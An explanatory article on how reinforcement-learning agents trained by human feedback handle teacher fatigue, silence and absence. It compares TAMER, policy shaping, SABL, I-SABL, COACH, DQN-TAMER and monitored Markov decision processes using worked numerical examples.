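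It is hard to predict whether a teacher will become stricter or more lenient. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes two opposite effects of making a target rare. People usually become less willing to report it, but in some experiments they start to count things as targets that they would earlier have rejected. The effect can depend on whether people are told after each decision if they were right. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, people who got this information became more reluctant to report rare targets, and without it the effect disappeared or reversed slightly. Live teachers seldom get such information, so as an agent's errors become rare, its teacher might start punishing faults that were acceptable earlier in the session.

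Adding more teachers would help if their standards drifted in different directions, since the changes would partly cancel. It would not help if the same conditions pushed everyone the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about the paid raters whose preferences companies use to train language models. They use "rater state" for a rater's mood, attention and self-control while working. If a fraction f of the judgements come from raters in an altered state, and that state changes the probability of choosing a certain answer by δ, then

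average preference = original preference + f × δ

If 20% of judgements are affected and those shift by 15 percentage points, a preference of 50% becomes 53%. The number of labels doesn't appear in the equation, so collecting more wouldn't reduce the bias. If raters who work under the same conditions also tend to make similar judgements, the data contain less information than the same number of independent judgements would. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

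Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that validate a person's feelings at once and delay practical advice. They have not shown that this happens. Their paper is a plan for an audit, with five predictions to test, and it concerns distress more than tiredness. The audit looks for that style in language models' answers, for example by measuring how early validation appears and how much of it there is compared with advice. It does not measure the raters. A planned pilot on three versions of one open model would test whether the measurements are reliable, not whether tired or distressed raters caused the style. Only one prediction, that raters' taste for validation grows with their exposure to upsetting material, tests raters directly, and it requires data that companies keep private.

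### Frequency against accuracy

If tired teachers respond less often and less accurately, it matters which change does more harm. In a 2019 simulation by Cruz and colleagues, *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, the "consistency" of advice (how often it was sensible) mattered more than its frequency. A simulated robot learned to wipe a table with a sponge while moving a cup out of the way. It received 1 for finishing, −1 for a mistake that made the task impossible, and −0.01 for every other step. A second agent, which had already learned the task, sometimes told the robot what to do next. The researchers also varied how often the robot obeyed.

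When 75% of the advice was right, learners did no better than they would have alone. At 80% they still benefited little, but at 95% they did nearly as well as learners whose advice was always right.

Accuracy mattered so much because one bad instruction could end an attempt. A learner that follows six pieces of advice to clean a table has an 18% chance that all six are right if consistency is 75%, and a 74% chance if it is 95%. When the advice was poor, learners that ignored most of it did better than those that followed more of it. When the advice was perfect, even learners that followed it only a quarter of the time did much better than those without a teacher.

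Later work has added less than hoped. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (2020) repeats a warning from earlier research that inconsistent advice can be worse than none. *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests feedback frequency again, in robotic tasks with continuous movement, because earlier results seemed to conflict. In one study it reviews, very frequent feedback delayed the start of learning, but those learners reached their final performance at the same time as the others. The researchers in that study suspected that too much advice could slow learning even if all of it was correct.

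The 2019 result may not carry over to praise and punishment, because the teacher in that study gave instructions, and the robot immediately carried out even the mistaken ones. A mistaken "good" does harm more slowly, by changing the agent's estimate of an action, and later feedback can correct that estimate if the teacher is still paying attention.

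## What a learner can infer from silence

Users left about 95% of Cobot's actions without a response, so what Cobot learned depended heavily on how it treated silence. Learning algorithms either count a silent step as a reward of zero, skip the update, treat the silence as approval, or estimate what the individual teacher means by it.

### Zero reward or no update

Cobot counted each silence as zero, which lowers the estimate of any action the teacher has praised. Suppose an agent scores praise as +1 and punishment as −1, and ranks actions by their average score. An action praised five times has an average of 1. If the teacher then gives no response the next ten times, the average falls to 0.33. More silence would bring it close to 0, which is also the score of an action the agent has never tried. An agent that skipped silent steps would keep the average at 1.

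It is also unclear what an agent should do after a zero. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2014) point out that a zero is better than a punishment, which is a reason to keep the action, but worse than praise, which is a reason to try another.

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a 2011 method that scored praise as +0.5, punishment as −0.5 and silence as 0. Agents learned useful behaviour when the feedback was consistent, but their policies got worse when it became less consistent over time. A teacher who tapers praise is inconsistent because the same action earns +0.5 early on and 0 later. Over a long session, the zeros could weaken behaviour that the teacher still wants.

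TAMER agents differ in how they treat silence, so knowing that an experiment used TAMER is not enough to tell how its agent handled it. Knox and Stone's original agent skipped the update when the signal was zero. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues suspended learning until the next signal arrived, and they note that an earlier version of TAMER did not.

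Skipping the update when the teacher is silent suits an absent teacher, but it wastes information from a reward-focused one, who rewards correct actions and stays silent after wrong ones. If the agent tries a wrong action and gets no response, its estimate stays the same and it is no more likely to try something else.

### Policy shaping

Policy shaping also skips silence, but it treats praise and punishment as evidence about which action is right instead of as rewards to add up. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, calculate

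probability that an action is right = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

Here C is the assumed accuracy of the teacher's feedback, and D is the number of times the teacher has praised the action in that situation minus the number of times they have punished it. Before any feedback, D is 0 and the probability is 0.5. If C is 0.7, one praise raises the probability to 0.70, a second to 0.84 and a third to 0.93, while a single punishment lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3. If C is 0.5, the feedback is no better than chance and the probability stays at 0.5.

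The agent also learns from a coded reward, and it multiplies the probabilities from the two sources. Suppose its own experience puts the probability of moving left at 60% and right at 40%, and the teacher has praised moving right twice. The products are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for left and 0.4 × 0.84 = 0.34 for right. After rescaling these to add up to 1, the agent moves right 53% of the time.

Silence doesn't change D, so an action the teacher praised once and then ignored a hundred times has the same probability as one the teacher praised once and never saw again.

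Griffith and colleagues tested the method on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They scaled scores so that 0 matched a learner without a teacher and 1 was the best possible performance. With a simulated teacher who responded to every action and was always right, agents scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. When the teacher responded half the time and was right 80% of the time, the scores were 0.13 and 0.22. The simulated teacher fell silent at random, so the learner lost no information by ignoring silence. It would lose information if the teacher were a person who withheld praise from bad moves.

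The method also kept the accuracy C fixed for the whole session. In these games, setting C too low made agents learn little from the teacher, while setting it too high helped. But the researchers warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially if feedback is very infrequent. A tiring teacher who responds less often and less accurately could create both conditions. The researchers suggest estimating C during the session instead.

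### Silence as approval

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues had 26 volunteers watch five-minute videos of Pac-Man games and press one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after each move to give them time to judge it, but on average they gave no response 30% of the time.

The researchers then trained agents on this feedback, varying only the meaning they assigned to silence. Agents learned best when silence counted as "good". In a later round, they told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. Even with those volunteers' feedback, counting silence as "good" worked better than counting it as "bad".

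This is weak evidence that people are silent when they approve. The researchers had played the games in the videos, and their moves were better than random. When they ignored the volunteers' feedback and labelled every move "good", agents did better than when they labelled every move "bad". Counting silence as approval may therefore have helped because it steered agents towards a competent player's moves. In live training, many of an agent's early moves are poor, and the same rule would reinforce them.

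Telling teachers how the learner will interpret silence can make their feedback worse. Without such instructions, volunteers' feedback produced average scores of 462 on one board and 413 on another, compared with 426 and 354 for agents without a teacher. Telling volunteers that silence would mean "good" lowered the scores to 447 and 371, which removed much of the benefit of having a teacher. Telling them that it would mean "bad" made little difference (459 and 410). All the volunteers received their instructions late in the experiment, so boredom or practice can't easily explain why feedback got worse only in the group told that silence meant "good".

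There is a theoretical argument for treating silence as approval in some settings. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, some of them unstated. A person watching a robot with an off switch can press it or do nothing. If letting the robot continue is worth R to that person and stopping it is worth S, then

probability of doing nothing = e^(bR) / (e^(bR) + e^(bS))

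where b measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If b is 1 and continuing is better by 2, the person leaves the robot on 88% of the time. If continuing is worse by 2, the figure is 12%. Each time the person does nothing, the robot gains evidence that its plan is acceptable. Training a robot by taking control when it goes wrong often relies on the same reasoning.

The argument fails if the person isn't there. Someone in another room will do nothing whether the plan is good or terrible, so their inaction isn't evidence for either. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that unstated options are risky because the robot can't observe them and its designer may get them wrong. Their model of praise and punishment allows only those two responses, not silence.

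### SABL

Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) can treat silence as approval, as disapproval or as no evidence, depending on the teacher. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, introduced it for tasks in which each situation has one correct action. It uses three numbers to describe a teacher:

- ε, the error rate, is the probability that the teacher misjudges an action.
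- μ+ is the probability that the teacher stays silent after judging an action correct.
- μ− is the probability that the teacher stays silent after judging an action wrong.

A reward-focused teacher has a low μ+ and a high μ−, and a punishment-focused teacher has the reverse. A balanced teacher, who usually responds to both kinds of action, has low values for both. An inactive teacher has high values for both.

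The teacher first judges the action and then decides whether to respond, so a correct action can meet with silence in two ways. The teacher may judge it correctly and not bother to praise it, or misjudge it and not bother to punish it. The probability of silence is the sum of the probabilities of these two cases. The table shows the probability of each response, calculated the same way, for a reward-focused teacher with ε = 0.1, μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9. These values are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

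| Response | Probability after a correct action | Probability after a wrong action | Example values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) | ε(1 − μ+) | 0.81 and 0.09 |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ−) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) | 0.01 and 0.09 |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− | 0.18 and 0.82 |

Praise is nine times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one, so it counts 9 to 1 in the action's favour, while punishment counts 9 to 1 against it. These ratios depend only on the error rate, because the teacher's style cancels out. Style affects only what silence implies. Here, silence counts about 4.6 to 1 against the action (0.82 divided by 0.18).

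SABL starts with equal probabilities for all the actions in a situation and takes the most probable one. After the teacher responds or stays silent, it multiplies each action's probability by the chance of that response or silence if that action were correct. It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

Suppose a virtual dog can run in four directions, each with a 25% chance of being right. It runs left, and the reward-focused teacher stays silent. The chance that left was right falls to 7%, and the chance for each of the other directions rises to 31%, so the dog tries one of those next. With a punishment-focused teacher, whose two silence probabilities are swapped, the same silence would raise left to 60%. If μ+ and μ− were equal, silence would be equally likely after right and wrong actions, so left would stay at 25% and the learner would be correct to ignore the silence.

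SABL gains confidence each time it gets the same evidence, while an averaging agent may not. Suppose an averaging agent scores praise as +1 and, because its teacher is punishment-focused, silence as +0.5. If the teacher praises an action once and then approves of it silently, SABL would become more confident in the action with each silence, but the averaging agent would lower its score from 1 towards 0.5. Loftin and colleagues note that this could eventually lead the averaging agent to abandon a correct action.

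### Inferring the teacher's style

SABL must be given μ+ and μ− in advance, but designers rarely know them. I-SABL (Inferring SABL) estimates them during the lesson. Where explicit feedback has already made the right action clear, the agent can check how often the teacher stayed silent after right and wrong actions. It can then use those rates to interpret silence in situations where the teacher has given little feedback.

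The algorithm starts with a guess about the correct action in each situation. Given that guess, it calculates the probability of each combination of μ+ and μ−, treating all combinations as equally likely beforehand. It uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the guess stops changing. The agent runs the algorithm after every response or silence, using the entire history of the session.

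For each situation, I-SABL chooses the action with the highest score:

score = α × (praise − punishment) + β × silences

The first part is the D of policy shaping, multiplied by a weight α that depends on the error rate. The second part, which is new, has a weight β that is positive if silence suggests an action was correct and negative if it suggests the action was wrong. For the reward-focused teacher in the table, α is about 2.2 and β about −1.5, so three silences cancel about two signals of praise. If β is zero, the agent ranks actions by D alone.

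### How common each style is

Loftin and colleagues tested these algorithms on people who taught a virtual dog to chase rats away from a field. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 places along the edge of the screen, and the dog had to run towards it. The first two studies used volunteers, many of them dog trainers. A later set used workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Some of them taught a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog, and the figures below combine all four.

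| Style | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

Dog training probably explains part of the difference. Trainers often rely on treats and avoid punishment, and in the first study people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. The Mechanical Turk workers also earned a bonus if the agent reached 90% accuracy, which gave them a reason to respond to everything. The researchers excluded Mechanical Turk sessions in which the agent learned less than half the task, and this may have removed some of the quieter teachers.

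The agent's appearance made no significant difference to people's training style. When the dog cried out after a punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 8% to 15% in the four versions where it made no sound. That difference wasn't significant either, although Loftin and colleagues conclude that the cry influenced people.

The volunteers' silences often meant "no", but most of the Mechanical Turk workers gave feedback on both right and wrong actions, so an agent would have learned less from their silences. A designer therefore can't assume that one feedback style is normal.

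### Does using silence speed up learning?

In the first volunteer study, 53% of SABL sessions ended with the dog choosing correctly in all 12 situations. Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two agents that averaged the feedback they received. One skipped silence, as TAMER does, and reached that level in 17% of sessions. The other counted silence as zero, as Cobot did, and reached it in 19%. How an averaging agent treated silence made almost no difference in these short lessons.

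SABL's lead must have come from its treatment of explicit feedback rather than from using silence. This version assumed a balanced teacher, with μ+ equal to μ−, so it ignored silence too. SABL treated a signal as evidence instead of a reward, and it kept only the last signal for each action, so a teacher could correct a slip by pressing the other key. The averaging agents added up all the signals.

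The second study is a better test because it compared this version of SABL with I-SABL. The dog learned the whole task in 50% of I-SABL sessions and 23% of SABL sessions, and I-SABL needed significantly fewer actions to teach it. The two did about equally well until the dog knew three-quarters of the task, which makes sense if I-SABL first needed explicit feedback to work out the teacher's style.

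Only 26 people completed a lesson in this study, and nearly all had some experience training dogs. Teachers were reward-focused at the start of 62 of the 83 sessions, compared with 64 of 144 in the first study, so I-SABL had many informative silences to learn from. It would probably gain less with teachers like those on Mechanical Turk.

Tests with simulated teachers show how assuming the wrong teaching style affects an agent's learning. The agent had to work out which of 48 squares in a grid was the goal and which obstacles to avoid. The table gives the average number of steps the agent needed to identify the teacher's intended behaviour.

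| Teacher | Agent infers the style | Agent knows the style | Agent ignores silence | Agent assumes the opposite style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 69 | 65 | 153 | Usually fails |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 51 | 191 | Usually fails |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the learning time, but the agent still learned. An agent that assumed the opposite of the teacher's style took silence after its mistakes as praise, or silence after its successes as criticism, and usually failed to find the right behaviour. If a designer has little idea why a teacher is silent, skipping the update is therefore safer.

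Using silence also saved the teacher work. With a punishment-focused teacher, I-SABL needed about 15 explicit signals, compared with 37 for the agent that ignored silence. But these simulated teachers behaved exactly as the algorithm assumed, and never left or changed their style.

### When the teacher is absent

An agent can badly misread silence if it doesn't know when the teacher is away. In this invented example, the reward-focused teacher described above is away for 90% of the steps, at random. The teacher is always silent when away, so the overall probability of silence is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.918 after a correct action and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.982 after a wrong one. Silence is therefore only 1.07 times as likely after a wrong action as after a correct one, but the agent treats it as 4.6 times as likely.

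The error grows quickly because the agent multiplies the ratios. For example, it might be 99% sure that an action is right and then get ten silences in a row.

| | Agent assumes the teacher is always watching | Agent allows for 90% absence |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of one silence against the action | 4.6 to 1 | 1.07 to 1 |
| Weight of ten silences | About 3.8 million to 1 | About 2 to 1 |
| Probability that the action is right, starting from 99% | About 0.003% | 98% |

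An agent that assumes the teacher is always watching would conclude after only four silences that the action was more likely wrong than right. After ten silences, the teacher would have to praise the action seven times to offset them.

A teacher's absence makes silence weaker evidence, but not praise. A teacher who is away 90% of the time praises less often, but praise is still nine times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one. An agent that accounted for the absence would therefore give praise its full weight and silence almost none.

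I-SABL could learn how much to read into silence if the teacher were absent at random from the start. In the equations, being away 90% of the time has the same effect as a μ+ of 0.91 and a μ− of 0.99, and I-SABL considers all values between 0 and 1. It would do worse if the teacher watched closely for half an hour and then left. The agent would learn from that half-hour that silence usually meant disapproval, and would keep interpreting it that way after the teacher had gone.

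### When the teacher's style changes

A style estimated from the whole session can also be wrong when the teacher is still present. In the first volunteer study, people kept the same style throughout 85% of sessions, but 10 of the 64 sessions that began as reward-focused became balanced in the second half. Loftin and colleagues say this switch often coincided with better performance by the agent, and suggest that people may have started punishing mistakes to protect what the agent had learned.

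Two participants described such changes. One began by rewarding every correct move and ignoring errors, and later rewarded correct moves only at random. The other allowed mistakes early on, because the dog was new to the task, and punished them once it had learned. For both, silence started as a sign of disapproval and became neutral or even a sign of approval. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent this change.

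The agent's progress makes it hard to detect when a teacher switches from praising correct actions to punishing wrong ones. Suppose a reward-focused teacher stays silent after 10 of the first 100 correct actions and 45 of the first 50 wrong ones, then makes this switch as the agent improves. Of the next 55 actions, 50 are correct, and the teacher stays silent after 45 of them. The other five are wrong, and the teacher punishes four.

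Over the whole session, silence has followed 37% of correct actions and 84% of wrong ones, so the agent still treats it as disapproval. Recently, however, silence has followed 90% of correct actions and only 20% of wrong ones, so it now means approval. The agent now makes so few errors that most of the errors in its record are old.

The agent could give recent feedback more weight, but it would then have to estimate the teacher's feedback style from fewer examples, just when the teacher is responding less. The teacher may also taper praise on purpose. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's feedback depends on the agent's current policy, so μ+, the probability that the teacher stays silent after a correct action, can rise because the agent has improved. A model would then have to link silence to the agent's progress as well as to time.

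### Adding a hidden attention state

An agent could avoid some of these errors by estimating separately whether anyone is watching. If q is the probability that the teacher is watching, then

probability of silence = (1 − q) + q × probability that a watching teacher stays silent

A signal from the teacher shows that the teacher was watching at that moment, so the agent's estimate of q rises to 1. The estimate then declines as time passes without another signal. Silence also lowers the estimate, especially when the agent already assigns a high probability to its action being right.

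For example, suppose the probability q that the reward-focused teacher is watching is 50%, and the agent repeats an action it knows to be correct. A watching teacher would stay silent only 18% of the time, so one silence lowers q to 15%. The agent should then put little weight on the next silence, even after an unfamiliar action.

This approach also accounts for absences, which usually come in long stretches. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the teacher is away for an entire run of steps, and the agent repeats one action throughout. The evidence against the action peaks at about 1.07 to 1 after two silences and shrinks to 1.02 to 1 after ten, because a longer silence makes it more likely that the teacher has gone. SABL multiplies by the same ratio after each silence, so its confidence never levels off.

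Even this model can't always distinguish an absent teacher from one who is watching contentedly, because both are silent while the agent does well. A mistake by the agent would reveal the difference if the contented teacher would punish it. A camera could reveal it without the agent having to make a mistake, and some robots already use the teacher's attention to decide what to try next.

No published learner appears to infer both a changing teaching style and a hidden attention state. *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models* (2011), which came before SABL, addressed how to learn a task from a teacher whose way of giving feedback is unknown and unreliable. The system could start with a few signals it understood and learn the meaning of new ones. According to *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), a signal in this line of research may be a verdict on an action,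 the name of an action or a silence. However, a system could learn what a teacher's silence usually means and still not detect that the teacher has left.

*Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (2012) proposes a more general model, in which the agent interprets words, gestures, gaze and rewards by reasoning about the teacher's hidden intentions. The teacher's attention could be another hidden quantity in such a model. However, the agent can learn only when the teacher is present, so the proposal doesn't cover the teacher's absence, which is the most important case here.

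*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) goes further in one respect, because the agent starts without knowing what any signal means and works out from its interactions alone which signals indicate success. The method's guarantees assume, among other things, that the situation and the action affect the signal only through how well the agent did. A teacher who looks away during dull parts of a task would break this assumption, because the same success would earn praise in one situation and silence in another.

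## What happens to learned behaviour after feedback stops

An agent can keep learning after its teacher stops giving feedback. It may then lose a correct behaviour, keep an incorrect one, or adopt behaviour that nobody has judged. The outcome depends largely on how the learning algorithm stores past feedback.

### Extinction

In animal training, extinction is the fading of a learned behaviour that no longer earns a reward. The same thing happens to an agent that scores silence as zero. Suppose the agent keeps a value for each action and, after every step, moves that value a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest signal:

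new value = old value + learning rate × (signal − old value)

If praise has brought the value to 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, each step without feedback removes a tenth of the remaining value. The value falls to 0.35 after 10 such steps and 0.12 after 20.

A lower value doesn't always change what the agent does. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value will keep shelving cups correctly as long as every alternative has a value of zero or below. But the margin is now small enough for an accident to reverse the choice. One stray key press praising a wrong action raises its value from 0 to 0.1, and the correct action's value drops below 0.1 after 22 steps without feedback.

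Agents that choose partly at random start making mistakes sooner. Suppose an agent picks between two actions with probabilities proportional to e^(value/0.2). If the correct action has a value of 1 and the other has a value of 0, the agent chooses correctly 99% of the time. If the correct action's value falls to 0.12, that drops to 65%.

A long history of praise does little to preserve a learned behaviour when the agent uses a fixed learning rate. An agent that averages all its signals would still rate an action at 0.71 after 50 praises and 20 silences. With the fixed learning rate, the value after the same 20 silences is 0.12, whether the teacher had praised the action 50 times or 500. Designers choose fixed learning rates so that an agent can adapt when a teacher changes their mind, but this also makes the agent forget what it learned when the teacher merely stops giving feedback.

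### Fixation on early signals

If the learner makes no update when the teacher is silent, learned behaviour doesn't go extinct, but mistakes don't fade either. Policy shaping, for example, counts praise minus punishment and ignores silence. If the teacher is assumed to be right 90% of the time, two early praises give an action a 99% estimated probability of being correct (0.9² divided by 0.9² + 0.1²). Even if the praise was a mistake, that estimate stays the same for the rest of the session unless the teacher gives more feedback on the action.

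If a teacher mistakenly praises an action twice, an agent that assumes the teacher is right 90% of the time becomes about 99% sure that the action is right. Two punishments would lower that to 50%, and a third would lower it to 10%, but the agent receives none after feedback stops. An agent that also learns from a coded reward can eventually overrule the teacher, but its own experience would have to favour another action by more than 81 to 1 to outweigh the two praises. The problem is worse if the agent overestimates the teacher's accuracy. If the teacher is right only 70% of the time, the agent puts the chance that the praise was mistaken at about 1% when it is 16%.

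Early praise can also mislead even if it was accurate when given, because people judge an action against what the agent usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this effect, called policy-dependent feedback, by asking Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each worker that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog cut straight through the green squares, an alright one avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good one took the shortest permitted route.

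For two rounds the dog behaved as described. In the third round every dog took the longer route, starting with the same step from the same square. Whether people praised or punished that step depended on the dog's past behaviour. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had been training a bad dog rated the step +9.8 on average, those with an alright dog −18.3, and those with a good dog −10.8.

A policy-shaping agent would record the first group's praise as evidence that the longer route is correct. If the teacher was still there as the dog improved, they would probably begin to punish that route.

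### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues designed a learning algorithm around this finding and named it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It treats feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

advantage = value of the action − average value of what the agent does now

The average weights each action by the probability that the agent takes it. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the longer route 0.6 and the shortest permitted route 1. While the dog almost always crosses the green squares, the longer route has an advantage of about +0.6. Once the dog almost always takes the shortest permitted route, the longer route's advantage falls to about −0.4.

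Those signs match the ratings from people with bad and good dogs. The middle group fits less well, because these people punished an action that the dog already took every time, which has an advantage of zero. They may have been frustrated that two rounds of feedback had changed nothing, since the dog's behaviour was pre-programmed. The advantage is therefore only an approximate model of how people teach.

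It explains why praise fades. Suppose putting a cup on the right shelf is worth 1 and putting it on the wrong shelf is worth 0.

| Share of cups the robot puts on the right shelf | Advantage of the right shelf | Advantage of the wrong shelf |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 90% | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| 99% | +0.01 | −0.99 |

A teacher who followed this table would praise less and less as the robot improved, and would eventually give no feedback except a sharp punishment after a rare mistake. Silence is the correct signal for an action the robot has fully adopted.

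COACH changes the policy directly and doesn't store a score for each action. After each step,

change in policy = learning rate × signal × the direction that makes the action more likely

Each policy update is proportional to the feedback signal. Silence counts as zero, so it leaves the policy unchanged, while praise of any size makes the praised action more likely. In a simple version with a learning rate of 1, a robot that starts with a 50% chance of choosing the right shelf would reach 62%, 71% and 76% after three praises of +1. Twenty silent steps would leave it at 76%, and half-hearted praise of +0.5 would then raise it to 78%.

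TAMER, by contrast, treats each signal as a measurement of how good the action is, so weaker praise than before lowers the estimate. Skipping steps without feedback doesn't prevent this. MacGlashan and colleagues showed the effect on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Using TAMER, they taught it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, giving many quick rewards that the program added together. Then they taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder.

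When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after a single reward for this, it drove forward. The reward was so much smaller than the earlier burst that it lowered the robot's estimate for staying below its estimate for moving. A tired teacher who presses the key once instead of five times could cause the same unlearning.

With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in less than two minutes. It learned only three of them with TAMER. The demonstration shows that COACH tolerates fading praise, but not how well it would work over an afternoon with an ordinary user. The teacher was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked, and the training was too short for a teacher to tire.

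COACH has no protection against an error that appears after the teacher has left. Suppose the robot shelves cups correctly 99% of the time, and then the household buys wine glasses that belong in another cupboard. The robot puts them with the cups. A watching teacher would punish this at once, but an absent teacher sends no feedback, and COACH treats that silence the same way as silence from a satisfied teacher. Errors from incomplete training also persist, so the robot that stopped at 76% will go on putting about one cup in four on the wrong shelf.

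A teacher who looks away can later reinforce an error they didn't see. COACH keeps a fading record of recent actions, known as an eligibility trace, so that one signal can reward a whole sequence. On the TurtleBot, the credit an action received from an ordinary signal halved with roughly every half-second that had passed since the action. The strongest praise, +4, used a much longer record, in which credit took nearly four minutes to halve. If a teacher looks away for a minute, misses an error at the start of that minute and sends +4 on looking back, the error gets about 83% as much credit as the latest action. The researchers' controller let the teacher pause training, which would prevent this if the teacher remembered to do it.

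### Drift

Behaviour can also move away from what the teacher taught when the agent has another source of reward. Many agents learn from both a teacher and a coded reward, and the coded reward continues after the teacher stops giving feedback.

DQN-TAMER, the method by Arakawa and colleagues, builds this shift in. It keeps one estimate of future coded reward, Q̂, and another of human feedback, Ĥ. It usually takes the action with the highest total of

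coded weight × Q̂ + human weight × Ĥ

Both weights start at 1, but the agent multiplies the human weight by 0.9999 at every step. The weight halves in about 6,900 steps and falls to 5% in about 30,000.

Suppose a teacher has trained a robot to carry drinks around a carpet instead of across it, so that Ĥ is 1 point higher for the route around than for the shortcut. The coded reward depends only on speed, so Q̂ is 0.2 points higher for the shortcut. The robot will keep off the carpet for about 16,000 steps, or four and a half hours at one step per second, and then start to cross it, although the teacher's wishes haven't changed.

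Arakawa and colleagues deliberately faded out the feedback. In their tasks, the real goal was to earn the coded reward, and human feedback was a way to reach that goal sooner. They used an 8 × 8 maze and a game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger on a 5 × 5 grid to test what happens when the feedback ends. A program acted as the teacher, giving +1 when the agent moved closer to its goal and −1 otherwise, and stopped permanently after 30 attempts at the task.

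DQN-TAMER, which learned from both the teacher and a coded reward, outperformed every other method in the comparison, including one that learned only from the coded reward. It kept improving after the teacher had gone, while Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER that learned only from the teacher, stagnated. This is a good reason to give an agent a second source of reward, if one can be coded. We can learn little from it about how to handle a teacher's silence, because Deep TAMER had nothing else to learn from.

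The simulated teacher was also easy for the agent to do without, because it applied the same standard until it stopped giving feedback. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) points out that human feedback tends to be positive, depends on the agent's policy and changes over time, and that a rule based on distance may not represent it well. The simulated teacher's rule also ignored walls, so it would wrongly punish an agent for stepping away from the goal to get around one. Fading out the teacher would then help the agent partly by removing these mistakes.

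### Early, regular and late feedback

The damage from a teacher's silence probably depends on when in training the silence occurs. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) compared advice given mainly early in training, at regular intervals, and mainly late. The agents learned Pac-Man on a 5 × 5 board with two pieces of food and one ghost. In the experiments with people, ten volunteers each completed five training runs. Each run covered 30,000 games, took 1 to 1.5 hours and by default called for advice on about 1% of steps.

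Yu and colleagues found that early advice made learning far more efficient than regular or late advice, but they show this as learning curves and give no size for the effect. The set-up also favoured early advice, because the agent's weight on human advice started at 1 and fell by 1/30,000 after each game. Advice in game 27,000 counted for only a tenth as much as advice in the first. Late advice might have done better at full weight.

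The result is reassuring about a teacher who starts well and then tires, but only if the agent has a coded score to learn from afterwards. An agent learning from Pac-Man's score would gradually discover an early mistake, but without a score it would retain the mistake, as in the policy-shaping example.

The results of the 2022 robot-arm experiments on feedback frequency, mentioned earlier, are less simple. A program again played the teacher. When a simulated arm moved away from its target, the program could make it undo the move and try another. The researchers varied the chance of this intervention from 0 to 99% and trained 20 agents at each level on each of five tasks.

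No level of correction was best throughout. With a seven-joint arm, low and medium levels gave the best early results, while very high levels made them significantly worse. With one of the four-joint arms, very high levels helped early but significantly harmed results by the end. The researchers suspect that constant correction made the task too easy, so the agents encountered too few of their own errors to learn from them.

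In a further trial with a two-joint arm, they raised the level in stages from 0 to 50% and then 99%. Performance dipped briefly after each change, but over the whole run these agents did better than agents with a constant level. A tiring teacher follows the opposite schedule. The experiment doesn't show what a falling level would do, because they didn't test one and a coded reward for reaching the target remained available throughout training.

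### Monitored Markov decision processes

Since 2024, researchers at the University of Alberta have studied lost feedback more directly. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) separate the reward for an action from whether the agent observes that reward. Their example is a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. The robot receives no punishment, but the spill is as bad as if the owner had been watching.

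Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the actions, the probability of each action leading from one state to another, and a reward for each action. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, which has its own states, such as "owner at home", and its own actions, such as "ask for feedback". The environment produces a reward after every action, and the monitor either passes it on or sends the symbol ⊥, which means "unobserved", not zero. The agent's goal is to maximise the total reward, including rewards it never sees and any rewards or penalties from the monitor.

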